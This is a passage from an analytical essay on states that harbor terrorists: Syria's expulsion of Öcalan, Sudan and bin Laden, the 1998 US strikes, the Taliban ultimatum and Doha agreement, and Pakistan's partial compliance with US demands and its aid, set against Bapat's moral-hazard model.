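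The Washington Institute doubted that the deal would last. Syria had made most of the promises before, and the Syrian official who signed the minutes had also signed the 1993 protocol. A month later, Turkish officials were reportedly complaining about slow progress. But at a meeting in February 1999 the Turkish delegation said it was satisfied, and relations stayed good until the Syrian civil war began in 2011, according to Al Majalla. The monitoring may have helped, but Turkey's apparent readiness for war had also given Syria a reason to comply.

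### Sudan and the departure of bin Laden

Sudan's Islamist government took in bin Laden in 1991, along with many other foreign militants, and the United States put the country on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1993. In June 1995 gunmen tried to kill Mubarak in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Ethiopia blamed Sudan for sheltering three of the suspects.

The United Nations Security Council asked Sudan to extradite the three men in January 1996. Sudan did not, and in April the Council imposed penalties through *Security Council resolution 1054 (1996) on sanctions against Sudan*. The Council again demanded that Sudan hand over the men and stop giving "shelter and sanctuary to terrorist elements". From 10 May, other states had to reduce the staff of Sudanese embassies and restrict travel by Sudanese officials and soldiers. These penalties were small compared with a Turkish invasion, but they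 were certain to take effect.

Bin Laden left for Afghanistan that same month, after Sudan pressed him to go. In August Sudan's ambassador told the UN Security Council's *3690th Meeting* (1996) that his government had reintroduced entry visas and expelled every foreigner who worried other states, "especially those called the Arab Afghans", the Arab veterans of the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Sudan had not handed over the three suspects, and the ambassador said it did not have them. He said one had landed at Khartoum airport just after the attack and slipped away before Ethiopia sent his details, another was giving interviews from Afghanistan, and the third probably did not exist.

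The Council was not persuaded. That day it threatened further sanctions if Sudan did not extradite the men within 90 days, as MEES's *Security Council Threatens Sudan With Further Sanctions* (1996) reported. The ambassador's question was fair if his facts were right, and it shows how a demand for a particular person can become impossible to meet while the sanctions continue. But a guilty host would have said the same thing. Sudan's actions suggest that it was willing to lose guests it could send away quietly. Bin Laden was rich, but he was fairly easy to expel because he had no Sudanese following that could have fought the government over him.

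### The American strikes of August 1998

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States struck al Qaeda camps near Khost in Afghanistan and the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with missiles. In his *Address to the Nation on Military Action Against Terrorist Sites* (1998), President Clinton said that both countries had "been warned for years to stop harboring and supporting these terrorist groups" and that "countries that persistently host terrorists have no right to be safe havens."

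Those two sentences already contain much of the 2001 doctrine. Clinton used the verb "harboring", applied it to governments, and treated their conduct as a reason why the United States could use force on their territory. He also included refusal, which Bush's first statement did not. Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, made the same point to the Security Council in his *Letter dated 20 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998), which said that the strikes came only after "repeated efforts" to make Sudan and the Taliban end their cooperation with bin Laden. A government that has received such warnings can hardly plead ignorance, so both men implied that the host governments knew, but neither mentioned whether those governments had the capacity to act.

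The main difference was the penalty. Clinton said hosts had no right to shelter terrorists undisturbed, but he did not say that they shared the terrorists' guilt. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Military Action Against Terrorist Sites* (1998), he explained that the military had chosen targets that directly helped the terrorists. Bush dropped that limit on targets in 2001.

Al-Shifa fits the 1998 position less well than the camps do. It was a factory in the Khartoum area, and Clinton justified the attack partly by saying that bin Laden's organization had "extensive ties to the government" of Sudan. In *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Sandy Berger and Mike McCurry* (1998), Berger said there was "no question in my mind" that the plant made a chemical used in VX, a nerve agent, and that the United States had physical evidence. He acknowledged that it might also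 have made medicines. Sudan denied the charge and sent the Security Council documents to refute it (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*, 1998). Many governments sympathized with the complaint that the United States had attacked before proving its case, but the news agency IPS judged that the United Nations was unlikely to act on it, partly because Sudan was so unpopular with its neighbors.

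The attack on Sudan, two years after the country got rid of bin Laden, sent a bad signal to hosts deciding whether to comply. Richardson answered that bin Laden still had support facilities there, so Sudan had complied only partially. If so, a government that expected credit for a first step learned that it might get none, which reduces the incentive to take one.

The strikes did not change much either. The next day, the Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. Casey (2022), in *Missile Attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan (1998)*, finds that neither government significantly altered its position. The damage was brief and fell mostly on the group's property, so it gave the hosts little reason to expect anything worse. A Washington Institute analysis published days after the address described it as the basis of a new policy but predicted that the United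 States would apply that policy selectively. There was already some sign of selectivity. A reporter at Berger's briefing asked why Afghanistan, if it was such a haven, was not on the American list of terrorist states. The White House spokesman, Mike McCurry, referred the question to the State Department.

### What expulsion achieved

Grotius allowed a ruler to expel an offender instead of surrendering him. Hosts have reason to prefer expulsion because it satisfies the threatening state without the humiliation of an extradition, but its effect on safety depends on where the offender goes next.

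No country hosted Öcalan for long after he left Syria, as Turkey and the United States pressed one government after another. Greece was ready to arrest him, and he moved on to Russia, then Italy, then Kenya. Turkish agents seized him in Nairobi in February 1999, and a Turkish court convicted him that summer. He had told Khaddam that once he was outside Syria, his enemies would have him under their control. While he was in Rome, however, the outcome had looked much less favorable to Turkey. Two-thirds of the readers who answered an unscientific newspaper poll thought Turkey had been better off with him fighting from Syria than campaigning in the West. After the Adana agreement, 300 to 400 of his PKK fighters reportedly moved from Syria to northern Iraq. Baghdad had lost control there, so no one could have made it expel them.

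Governments did not pursue bin Laden in the same way after he left Sudan. Sudan's ambassador stressed in August 1996 that no state had accused any of the foreigners his country had expelled, so no government was waiting to arrest them. The move hurt bin Laden at first, and the 9/11 Commission judged that he left Sudan significantly weakened. But within two years, by Richardson's account, his organization had an extensive network of camps, arsenals and training facilities in Afghanistan.

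Bin Laden's new hosts, the Taliban, were also harder to threaten. The Security Council had penalized Sudan by restricting its embassy staff and its officials' travel, but similar penalties would have had little effect on the Taliban, whom most governments did not recognize. Pressure on one host can therefore drive a group toward the hosts least susceptible to pressure, because those are the ones that will keep it. To prevent this, the threatening state has to pursue the group from one refuge to the next, as Turkey did with Öcalan, or obtain custody of its leaders before they leave the first.

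## The ultimatum to the Taliban

No host fits the harboring doctrine better than Afghanistan under the Taliban. By October 2001, the Taliban had sheltered bin Laden for about five years. The Security Council had twice demanded that they give him up, and American diplomats had repeatedly warned that the United States would hold them responsible for what he did next. After September 11, Bush made his demands in public and waited before attacking. The five conditions of the harboring argument should therefore hold in this case if they hold in any.

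### Warnings and sanctions before the attacks

The Taliban's account of bin Laden kept changing. In 1996 they told American officials that he was not in their territory and would get no haven for attacks on the West, according to Long War Journal's *The Taliban on al Qaeda* (2012). A year later they admitted that they were letting him stay, on the understanding that he took no part in such attacks. In December 1997 a Taliban delegation told the State Department that they had inherited him from the previous regime and that he would cause more trouble in Iran if they expelled him. *The Taliban File* (Gandhi, 2003) summarizes the declassified cable describing this meeting, which is held at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

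The Taliban came closest to giving up Osama bin Laden in the summer of 1998, when their leader, Mullah Omar, promised the Saudi intelligence chief, Prince Turki bin Faisal, that they would expel bin Laden. Then al Qaeda bombed two American embassies, and American missiles hit al Qaeda camps in Afghanistan. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004), Omar went back on his word when Turki returned in September, and the two sides shouted at each other. Saudi Arabia, one of only three countries that recognized the Taliban as a government, then suspended relations.

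After the bombings, the United States formally warned the Taliban that it would hold them directly responsible for any attack on Americans anywhere by bin Laden's network, as long as they gave it sanctuary. This warning went further than Clinton's public speech and was close to Bush's principle, but the United States delivered it privately and only to the Taliban and Sudan. Diplomats repeated it for almost three years. An October 1998 cable, summarized in *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias 2005), recommended more pressure soon because the memory of the missile strikes was "a wasting asset". The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004) recounts that Michael Sheehan, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, repeated the warning in December 1999, with virtually no sign of a response. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn cites a State Department document from June 2001 with the same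 message. Gandhi counts more than 30 American requests to expel bin Laden, only three of them in the Bush administration's first year.

The Security Council added sanctions in resolution 1267, which it adopted unanimously on 15 October 1999. The resolution gave the Taliban 30 days to surrender bin Laden. If they did not, every state would have to ground Taliban aircraft and freeze Taliban funds. According to the text in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999), they could send him to a country that had indicted him, one that would hand him over to such a country, or one that would arrest him and bring him "effectively" to justice. The Council promised to lift the sanctions once they had surrendered him. It also insisted that they stop sheltering and training terrorists, but did not make this a condition for lifting the sanctions.

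The Taliban let the deadline pass. In December 2000 the Council adopted resolution 1333 by 13 votes to none, with China and Malaysia abstaining out of concern for ordinary Afghans. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Wide New Measures Against Taliban Authorities in Afghanistan* (2000) lists the new measures, which required states to stop supplying arms to Taliban territory, withdraw their military advisers and close Taliban offices abroad. The Council now also demanded that the Taliban close the training camps and asked for UN confirmation that they had. The arms embargo was the most serious penalty, because the Taliban were still fighting the Northern Alliance, their main rival in the civil war, but Pakistan kept supplying the Taliban with arms.

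According to the 9/11 Commission, none of this had any visible effect on Omar, who cared little about foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims. At the end of 1999 his ministers voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden. In October 2000 al Qaeda killed 17 American sailors aboard the USS *Cole* in Yemen, and the United States did not strike back, which gave Omar some reason to think that being held "directly responsible" would have few consequences for him.

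### The demands of 20 September

Bush's demands were much broader than the Council's. In his speech to Congress, Bush told the Taliban to:

- deliver all al Qaeda leaders in Afghanistan to the United States;
- release the foreigners they had unjustly imprisoned;
- protect foreign journalists, diplomats and aid workers;
- close every terrorist training camp permanently, and hand over every terrorist and everyone in their support structure to "appropriate authorities";
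- give the United States full access to the camps, to check that they had closed.

Bush wanted thousands of people handed over and al Qaeda's leaders in American custody, whereas the Council had named one man and left room for a trial in a third country. According to the 9/11 Commission, the State Department's draft from the week before was also narrower than Bush's demands. It listed the handover of bin Laden and his chief lieutenants, including his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, along with information about al Qaeda, the closing of the camps, the release of foreign prisoners and compliance with the UN resolutions.

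The draft also proposed a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. Bush gave no date, but he said that the Taliban must act "immediately" and that the demands were "not open to negotiation or discussion". The bombing began 17 days later, so the Taliban had more time than the State Department had planned, though they could not have known how long they had.

### What the Taliban offered

On the day of Bush's speech, a council of Afghan clerics asked the government to persuade bin Laden to leave. American officials said this was not enough (Los Angeles Times, *Bush Vows Firm ‘Justice,’ Lists Demands to Taliban*). The request left the decision to bin Laden, did not address the camps, and would at best have moved him to another country, as his departure from Sudan had. The next day the Taliban refused to hand him over (Ross, 2001, *Bush warns Taliban to turn over bin Laden or else*).

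The Taliban also wanted evidence of bin Laden's guilt. This was a reasonable request, and Bush had offered little in public beyond comparing al Qaeda to the mafia. But they had asked before, in November 1998, when they gave the United States until the 20th to submit evidence to their supreme court, which found it insufficient. Omar's aide Wakil Ahmed later told an American diplomat that they had never shown the court a video the United States had sent, because it contained "nothing new". He also suggested that Saddam Hussein was behind the embassy bombings, according to the cables Elias summarizes. The Security Council's demand did not depend on the Taliban's opinion of the evidence. After the September attacks, it told them to carry out its resolutions "immediately and unconditionally", as UN News' *Security Council urges Taliban to comply with texts ordering bin Laden handover* reported.

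On 7 October, hours before the bombing began, the Taliban's ambassador in Pakistan offered to detain bin Laden and try him under Islamic law. The White House replied that the president's demands were not negotiable. After the 1998 ruling, it had little reason to trust such a trial.

A week into the bombing, a senior Taliban minister went further, saying that the Taliban would discuss sending bin Laden to a third country if the United States stopped the attacks and produced evidence. The country would have to be one that would never give in to American pressure. Bush refused, saying that there was nothing to negotiate and that bin Laden's guilt was already known. A transfer to a third country could in principle have satisfied resolution 1267, but a country chosen for its ability to resist the United States might not have tried him at all.

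### The wrong, the knowledge and the capacity

The wrong is the easiest of the five conditions to establish. Bin Laden denied al Qaeda's responsibility for the attacks in September 2001 but openly claimed them in 2004. Even without those attacks, the embassy bombings would meet the condition. A New York jury had convicted four of his followers for those bombings in May 2001.

Knowledge is harder to establish, because the Taliban could know what al Qaeda was without knowing about the plot. They certainly knew what al Qaeda was, since they knew about the American indictment and the camps, and foreign diplomats had complained about both for years. An intelligence report cited by the 9/11 Commission quoted bin Laden as saying that Omar had let him act in any country and had asked only that he not claim attacks in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia, though bin Laden had reason to boast. Some evidence also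 suggests that at least part of the Taliban government expected an attack. Wakil Ahmed, who became foreign minister, later claimed that he had warned the United States before September 2001 that one was coming. Dawn writes that an American official did not deny this and told the BBC, "We were hearing a lot of that kind of stuff".

The Commission concluded, however, that Omar opposed attacking the United States when al Qaeda's leaders argued over it that summer. Nothing suggests that he chose the targets or helped with the operation. The Taliban still meet the second condition, because it requires only that a host know about the group and what it does. Bush's stronger charge, that the Taliban were "committing murder" by aiding the group, would need evidence about the plot itself.

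Whether the Taliban could comply depended on the demand. They controlled most of the country and could probably have arrested one man. Bin Laden lived near Kandahar, their capital, and in December 1998 American intelligence expected him to spend a night in part of the governor's residence there. Omar also had the authority to order an arrest, since he had executed at least one subordinate who opposed his policy on bin Laden. But arresting bin Laden would have hurt the Taliban, because he had spent large sums to help them and, according to Bush, al Qaeda supported them in controlling the country.

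Handing over every terrorist in Afghanistan would have been harder. The camps held thousands of armed men, some of whom were fighting on the Taliban's side in the civil war. Even if the Taliban had wanted to, they could hardly have rounded them all up "immediately". They could have met the Council's main demand, but probably not all of Bush's.

### Refusal, or terms nobody could meet?

Whether the Taliban refused, as the fourth condition requires, is the most contested part of the case. On one reading they did, many times. They broke their promise to Prince Turki, held a court hearing without the American video, and did not give in under two rounds of sanctions, the first of which they could have ended by surrendering one man. The United States also offered them an incentive to comply. In September 2000 the American ambassador to Pakistan, William Milam, told a Taliban official that the United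 States was "not out to destroy the Taliban" and that they could have "a different kind of relationship" once they had dealt with bin Laden. The two sides met again in Frankfurt that November, without result.

On the other reading, the terms of September 2001 were never meant to be met. The obvious precedent is Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in 1914. The State Department did not expect the Taliban to comply with even its own narrower draft, so while preparing the ultimatum it also planned for a coalition to enter Afghanistan. Bush recalled that he quickly realized he would have to send ground troops. He then added demands and ruled out talks. A Taliban leader might well have concluded that the Americans would attack whatever he did, and that giving up bin Laden would lose him an ally without preventing the attack.

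Before the attacks, there were also signs that some Taliban were looking for a way to stop sheltering bin Laden. Outside the Beltway's *U.S and Taliban Negotiated over Bin Laden in 1998*, a blog post quoting CNN, says that top Taliban officials discussed expelling or even assassinating him. In late 1999 Omar reshuffled his cabinet and hinted that bin Laden might leave, and American counterterrorism officials wondered whether he wanted "a face-saving way out". Two State Department officials suggested that the Saudis offer $250 million for bin Laden. The White House counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, objected to giving that much money to "a regime as heinous as the Taliban", and the idea went no further.

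But the comparison with Serbia is limited, because Serbia accepted nearly everything, while the Taliban accepted none of the central demands. Bush had no plan ready on 13 September, and what he told his advisers that day sounds like a real attempt at coercion. He wanted to strike the Taliban, pause to see whether they got the message, and hit them hard if they did not. If he had followed that approach, he would have had reason to pause when the Taliban offered to hand bin Laden to a third country. He kept bombing, perhaps because he no longer believed anything the Taliban said.

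From 1998 to 2000 the Taliban refused a demand they could have met. In September 2001 they faced a much larger demand, with little time and no talks. The fourth condition holds because of the earlier refusals, and would be doubtful if the only evidence were the 17 days after Bush's speech.

### What the war achieved

The United States imposed the penalty Bush had promised, attacking the Taliban's forces as well as al Qaeda's, and justified the war as self-defense. Kabul fell in mid-November and Kandahar in early December. The Taliban, who had suffered little harm from Clinton's missiles, lost control of the country.

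Al Qaeda lost its camps and many of its fighters, and it has not managed another attack on the United States on the scale of September 2001. But most of its leaders survived the first campaign. Bin Laden escaped over the mountains to Pakistan, where American commandos killed him in 2011. Overthrowing the Taliban had scattered al Qaeda, much as expulsion from Sudan had moved it to Afghanistan.

The Taliban also regrouped, fought for two decades and retook Kabul in August 2021. More than 2,400 American service members and far more Afghans had died in the war. The United States had shown that it could remove a host government quickly, but the government it helped to put in place collapsed as American troops withdrew.

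### The promise at Doha and the Taliban's return

The Americans left under an agreement they had signed with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, on 29 February 2020. The Taliban promised not to let any group or individual, including al Qaeda, use Afghan soil to threaten the security of the United States and its allies. They also promised not to host such groups or let them recruit, train or raise money. In return, the United States agreed to withdraw its forces within 14 months.

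The Taliban's promise resembles the one they described in 1997, under which bin Laden could stay if he behaved. They did not agree to hand anyone over or to break with al Qaeda itself. Bush had demanded full access to the camps, but his successors accepted the Taliban's word, and the published text has no provision for inspectors.

On 31 July 2022 an American drone killed al-Zawahiri, by then al Qaeda's leader, on the balcony of a house in central Kabul. He was one of the men the State Department had wanted the Taliban to surrender in September 2001. American officials said senior Taliban figures had known he was there. The Taliban denied it, and each side accused the other of breaking the Doha agreement.

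If the American account is right, the Taliban were again knowingly sheltering al Qaeda's leader, this time in the capital of a country they fully controlled. Under the principle of 2001, they should have shared his fate. The United States killed al-Zawahiri but did not attack the Taliban, which is closer to what Clinton did in 1998. Al Qaeda had not just killed 3,000 people, as it had in 2001, and few people in Washington wanted to invade Afghanistan again.

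The Taliban do seem to choose which groups on their soil to act against. *Cooperation with the Taliban to Counter Terrorism in Afghanistan* (Saul 2022) found that they were fighting the local branch of Islamic State, their enemy, but tolerated other groups and remained unwilling to act against al Qaeda. Saul's evidence on al Qaeda came from a UN monitoring report written two months before the Taliban took Kabul, but al-Zawahiri's presence in the city the next summer supports it. Saul thought sanctions might now have more effect than in Omar's time, since foreign money had paid for 75 percent of Afghan government spending before the takeover. He also warned that states might make separate deals, each getting a guarantee only against the groups that threatened it.

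The UN's sanctions monitors reported in 2025 that the Taliban's claim to have no terrorist groups on their territory was still not credible, and that the Taliban maintained a permissive environment for a range of such groups, including al Qaeda. Pakistan makes the same complaint and has bombed Afghanistan for sheltering insurgents who fight the Pakistani government.

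## Pakistan after September 2001

Pakistan now accuses the Taliban of sheltering its enemies, but it was once their main foreign backer. American documents obtained by the National Security Archive (2007) describe how Pakistan funded, armed and advised the Taliban in the years before the September 11 attacks. Pakistani officials denied supporting them. Less than two weeks before the attacks, they told visiting congressional staff that "we don't support, but inter-act with the Taliban".

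Pakistan was therefore an active sponsor of al Qaeda's host, and Bush's 20 September warning to nations that aid terrorists could easily have applied to it. But the United States needed Pakistan's help. Afghanistan has no coast, and the United States was on bad terms with Iran, so the best route for American aircraft and supplies ran across Pakistan.

### The seven demands

General Mahmud Ahmed, the head of Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence agency (ISI), was visiting Washington when the attacks happened. On 12 September Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage met him for 15 minutes. According to the cable about the meeting, summarized in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011), Armitage offered "a black-and-white choice, with no grey". Mahmud promised "unqualified support", although Armitage could not yet tell him what the United States would want.

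The next day, Armitage had a list of seven demands, which he asked Mahmud to present to Pakistan's military ruler, General Pervez Musharraf. The American ambassador, Wendy Chamberlin, told Musharraf that Bush had meant the Taliban, Pakistan's ally, when he spoke of those who harbor terrorists. The United States was not yet accusing Pakistan itself.

Musharraf consulted his commanders and accepted on 14 September. He said he had no conditions, only "points that required clarification". He asked whether the United States meant to strike the Taliban as well as bin Laden, and added that Pakistan wanted "a friendly government in Kabul". According to the Pakistani magazine Newsline (2003), he did not consult the country's political leaders.

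| Demand | What Pakistan did |
|---|---|
| Stop al Qaeda at the border, intercept arms shipments and end all logistical support for bin Laden | Arrested senior al Qaeda members, but bin Laden lived in Pakistan for years |
| Grant blanket overflight and landing rights | Opened its airspace, but closed the air and land supply routes from November 2011 to July 2012 |
| Give access to bases, ports and border areas | Let American forces use its bases |
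| Provide intelligence | Provided it, but suspended some of it in 2018 |
| Condemn the attacks and other terrorism in public | Did so |
| Cut off fuel, supplies and recruits to the Taliban | Dropped the Taliban government in 2001, but Afghan insurgents later drew support from Pakistani soil |
| Break relations with the Taliban, end support for them and help destroy bin Laden, if the evidence strongly implicated him and they kept harboring him | Broke relations in November 2001, but later, by American accounts, supported insurgents |

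The released text contains no demand that Pakistan arrest Taliban leaders who crossed its border. When Armitage presented the list, the Taliban still governed Afghanistan, and Pakistan was expected to stop supporting them. Within three months, many of them were in Pakistan.

### Did Armitage threaten to bomb Pakistan?

In September 2006 Musharraf told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that Armitage had threatened Pakistan through Mahmud. He quoted the message as "Be prepared to go back to the Stone Age" and called it "a very rude remark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Threatened to Bomb Pakistan, Musharraf Says*.

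Armitage denied threatening to bomb Pakistan. He confirmed telling Mahmud that Pakistan was either "with us or against us", but said he had no authority to threaten force. WUSF's *Armitage Denies Making Stone Age Threat* (2006) quotes him as saying, "I don't command aircraft". Dawn's *Armitage denies bombing threat* (2006) reported that a few days later he acknowledged "a very strong conversation" but insisted that the exchange about bombing "never happened".

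Musharraf was not in the room, so his account depends on what Mahmud told him. Pakistan's ambassador, Maleeha Lodhi, was there but declined to comment on Musharraf's claim, according to Dawn's *No threat issued*. In a separate interview she remembered Armitage saying, "History begins today for the United States" (Dawn). The archive's summaries of the cables mention no threat of bombing, though officials blacked out parts of the cables before releasing them. Musharraf also had reason to dramatize his account because his memoir was about to appear and a threat would help excuse an unpopular decision.

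The written evidence favors Armitage, but the dispute matters less than it seems to because Bush had announced the harboring doctrine the night before the first meeting. Even without an explicit threat, a general whose government armed the Taliban could infer that being "against us" might mean a US attack.

### What Pakistan gave and what it kept back

Pakistan's early help to the United States was substantial. In a November 2001 cable published by the National Security Archive (2010), the State Department called Pakistan's cooperation "unstinting". By then Musharraf had put five Islamist leaders under house arrest and replaced Mahmud as head of the ISI. Over the next 16 months, Pakistani and American agents caught several of al Qaeda's most important members in Pakistani cities, including Ramzi bin al-Shibh in Karachi and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September attacks,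 in Rawalpindi.

The Afghan Taliban had a much easier time in Pakistan. Their leadership council became known as the Quetta Shura, after the Pakistani city where it settled. A State Department paper for the vice president reported that some Taliban leaders operated "with relative impunity" in Pakistani cities and might still have support from the lower ranks of the ISI. Ronald Neumann, the American ambassador to Afghanistan, blamed the Taliban's resurgence in 2005 on the four years they had spent reorganizing in their sanctuary. In August 2007 Musharraf acknowledged that Afghan militants had support from Pakistani soil, though he said it came from the lawless border regions.

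Those regions were also the base of the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group allied with the Taliban. On 22 September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that the network operated from Pakistan "with impunity" and was "in many ways, a strategic arm" of the ISI (Arms Control Wonk's *Plain Speaking* (2011)). According to RFE/RL, he said that the Haqqanis had attacked the American embassy in Kabul that month "with ISI support". He also blamed them for a truck bomb that wounded 77 American soldiers.

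That testimony would put Pakistan among the active sponsors, or perhaps higher. But according to a press report reposted by the blog Pukhtunkhwa Times (2011), American military officials said that "support" meant broad assistance, not necessarily direction. Mullen told an interviewer that he would not change "a word" (ABC News' *Mullen Stands by His Pakistan Comments* (2011)). Pakistan denied the whole charge.

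### The raid on Abbottabad

Four months before Mullen testified, American commandos flew into Pakistan without telling its government and killed bin Laden. He was living in Abbottabad, a garrison town near the national military academy. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* describes the discovery that he had a haven in the country for years as a low point from which relations never recovered.

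Pakistan had sheltered Osama bin Laden, knowingly or not. Had its leaders known, Pakistan would have fitted Bush's original sentence better than any country except Afghanistan. American officials said they had no evidence that the leaders knew, though Pakistani authorities may have been negligent, or someone lower down may have helped him. Either way, the United States attacked bin Laden and not the Pakistani state, just as in 1998 it had struck al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and not the Taliban. Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and the American army in Afghanistan still depended on its roads.

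Pakistan demonstrated that dependence in November 2011, when it shut the supply routes for more than seven months after an American air strike killed 24 of its soldiers at a border post. In *The Leverage Paradox*, Hathaway asks how a much weaker Pakistan managed to deflect American power and often to gain leverage of its own, and Pakistan's control of the supply routes is one answer.

### What the United States paid

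Money had been part of the bargain from the start. By mid-November 2001 the United States had lifted sanctions on Pakistan and planned more than $1 billion in aid, up from about $75 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019) gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Security aid | Economic aid | Military reimbursements | Total |
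|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 | 6,920 | 9,457 | 12,125 | 28,502 |
| 2014 | 371 | 608 | 1,198 | 2,177 |
| 2015 | 343 | 561 | 700 | 1,604 |
| 2016 | 322 | 331 | 550 | 1,203 |
| 2017 | 305 | 285 | 0 | 590 |
| 2018 | 23 | 84 | 0 | 108 |
| All years | 8,284 | 11,326 | 14,573 | 34,183 |

The reimbursements, more than two-fifths of the total, paid Pakistan for supporting American operations and are technically not aid. President Donald Trump counted them as aid in January 2018, when he tweeted that the United States had "foolishly" given Pakistan more than $33 billion in aid and received "nothing but lies & deceit". The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called the claim about what the United States received false, and the arrests alone justify that judgment.

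Congress had attached conditions to the money since 2007, but presidents waived them on national security grounds from 2008 to 2016, according to *Pakistan and Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (Kronstadt, 2023). For 2015, Congress authorized up to $1 billion in reimbursements but made $300 million of it depend on a certification about the Haqqani network, a requirement the president could not waive. The administration never issued the certification, and Pakistan received only the other $700 million. The next year, Pakistan lost $350 million out of $900 million in the same way.

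In 2018 the Trump administration suspended most security aid, though smaller programs, mainly for border security, continued at about $20 million to $40 million a year. The United States had far fewer troops in Afghanistan than in 2011, so it needed Pakistan's roads less. Pakistan retaliated by withholding intelligence gathered from sources on the ground, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The Taliban kept their sanctuary in Pakistan for years after the suspension began, and the suspension was still largely in force in May 2023.

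### Bapat's argument about aid

*Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat 2011) offers one explanation for why the United States would keep paying a host that protected its enemies, and why the host would protect them while taking the money. A host that receives military aid only while it has a terrorist problem would lose the aid by defeating the terrorists. Economists call this kind of perverse incentive moral hazard.

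A simplified version, with fewer moves than Bapat's game, shows how it works. Let D be what the host would gain from the group's defeat, and K the cost of defeating it. Without aid, the host finishes the group off when

D > K

Aid pays for weapons and training, which lowers the cost of the campaign to k. But the host now loses future aid, worth M, if it wins. It therefore finishes the group off only when

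D > k + M

Aid makes the host more willing to win only if it saves the host more on the campaign (K − k) than the host would lose afterward (M). Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 30, K is 40, k is 20 and M is 25. The host does not act without aid, because K is greater than D, or with aid, because k + M is 45, which is also greater than D. It would act if the donor could credibly promise to keep paying after the victory, since the cost would then be only 20.

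Pakistanis had reason to distrust such a promise. According to the American embassy's summary in November 2001, Pakistanis were saying that they had helped in Afghanistan twenty years earlier, "and then America walked away and deserted us".

In Bapat's model, the donor keeps paying even though aid fails to disarm the terrorists, because it helps keep them out of power. Aid discourages the host from making a deal with them, since a settlement could also end the payments.

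The argument assumes that aid depends on the threat, that the host can influence how long the group lasts, and that the host values the aid enough to put up with the group. Bapat tested it on terrorist groups active between 1997 and 2006. In his estimates, American military aid lengthened a group's survival by 59 percent, and by 83 percent where the host's foreign policy was close to that of the United States. But donors send more aid to countries with groups that are hard to defeat, which would produce the same pattern. Bapat tried to correct for this by using each host's population and regime type to predict its aid. But both may affect a group's survival in ways other than through aid, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

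*Foreign Aid as Counterterrorism Policy* (Bandyopadhyay and Younas, 2008) models a donor and a host that both suffer from terrorism, so the host has its own reasons to fight it. Pakistan did suffer heavily. *Moral Hazard or State Capacity?* (Ijaz, 2021), a working paper using data from 1988 to 2010, finds that more American military aid was associated with less political violence inside Pakistan, especially near army headquarters. This is evidence against the idea that Pakistan kept every militant group alive for the money. It provides little evidence about the Haqqanis, who did most of their killing across the border.

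The timing of American aid is a bigger problem for Bapat's argument in this case. Pakistan armed the Taliban in the 1990s, when it received no American military aid, and the Taliban still had a sanctuary in Pakistan after the United States suspended military aid in 2018. Aid may have given Pakistan an extra reason to move slowly against the Taliban, but it cannot have been the main reason.

### India, weakness and divided institutions

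Rivalry with India explains Pakistan's behavior in both periods. Pakistan feared a pro-Indian government in Kabul, and in the autumn of 2001 it repeatedly asked the United States to keep the Northern Alliance, which India had supported, out of the city. The Alliance took Kabul anyway. To generals planning against India, the Afghan Taliban were insurance against an unfriendly Afghanistan. The rivalry also helps explain how Pakistan used American aid. *US foreign aid, interstate rivalry, and incentives for counterterrorism cooperation* (2014) finds that American aid can reduce terrorism in countries without an interstate rival but increases it in countries with one, and suggests this is because those countries spend the aid on arming against the rival.

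Limited capacity constrained Pakistan in the tribal areas. A Pakistani military official told an American diplomat in 2002 that the tribes had let the army in only while American firepower across the border "overawed" them, and that the army had since lost its chance. American diplomats who assessed the border region of Waziristan in 2005 thought local authorities were making "unprecedented efforts". Fair and Jones also write that the army had difficulty holding territory. But weakness on the frontier does not explain why Taliban leaders could live in cities where the state had arrested members of al Qaeda. An article published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that American officials mistook a lack of will for a lack of capacity, and that Pakistan went on helping militants because it could do so without losing American support. The claim about American support was nearly true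 until 2015, but not afterward.

A third explanation is that Pakistan had no single policy. The State Department's suspicion of the ISI's "lower echelons" fits this, as does the removal of Mahmud, who had urged the Americans to negotiate with the Taliban. Officers could have run old networks without orders from the top. But Musharraf replaced Mahmud as head of the agency within a month, so the army's leaders had some control over it. Disobedience alone also does not easily explain a sanctuary that lasted through several governments. *The Politics of Pakistani Strategy on the North West Frontier* (Staniland, Mir and Lalwani 2015) instead looks for a pattern in how the security leadership perceived each armed group and chose whether to repress it or work with it.

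Pakistan's rivalry with India seems to explain the most about its policy, because it accounts for which groups Pakistan fought and which it spared. Pakistan fought the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement that wanted to overthrow the government, and drove their leaders into Afghanistan in 2014. It was far more tolerant of groups that fought in Afghanistan or against India, and India has since bombed Pakistan over them. Capacity and internal divisions also affected how well Pakistan carried out the policy. The policy turned out badly as insurance. The Pakistani Taliban revived once the Afghan Taliban were back in power, and in January 2023 a bomb at a mosque in Peshawar killed at least 101 police officers.

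### How to recognize partial compliance

Pakistan's conduct was an example of partial compliance, in which a host meets the demands that require little sacrifice or serve its own interests, but does not act on those that would require it to give up something it values. Its cooperation is useful enough that the other side would lose a lot by punishing it.

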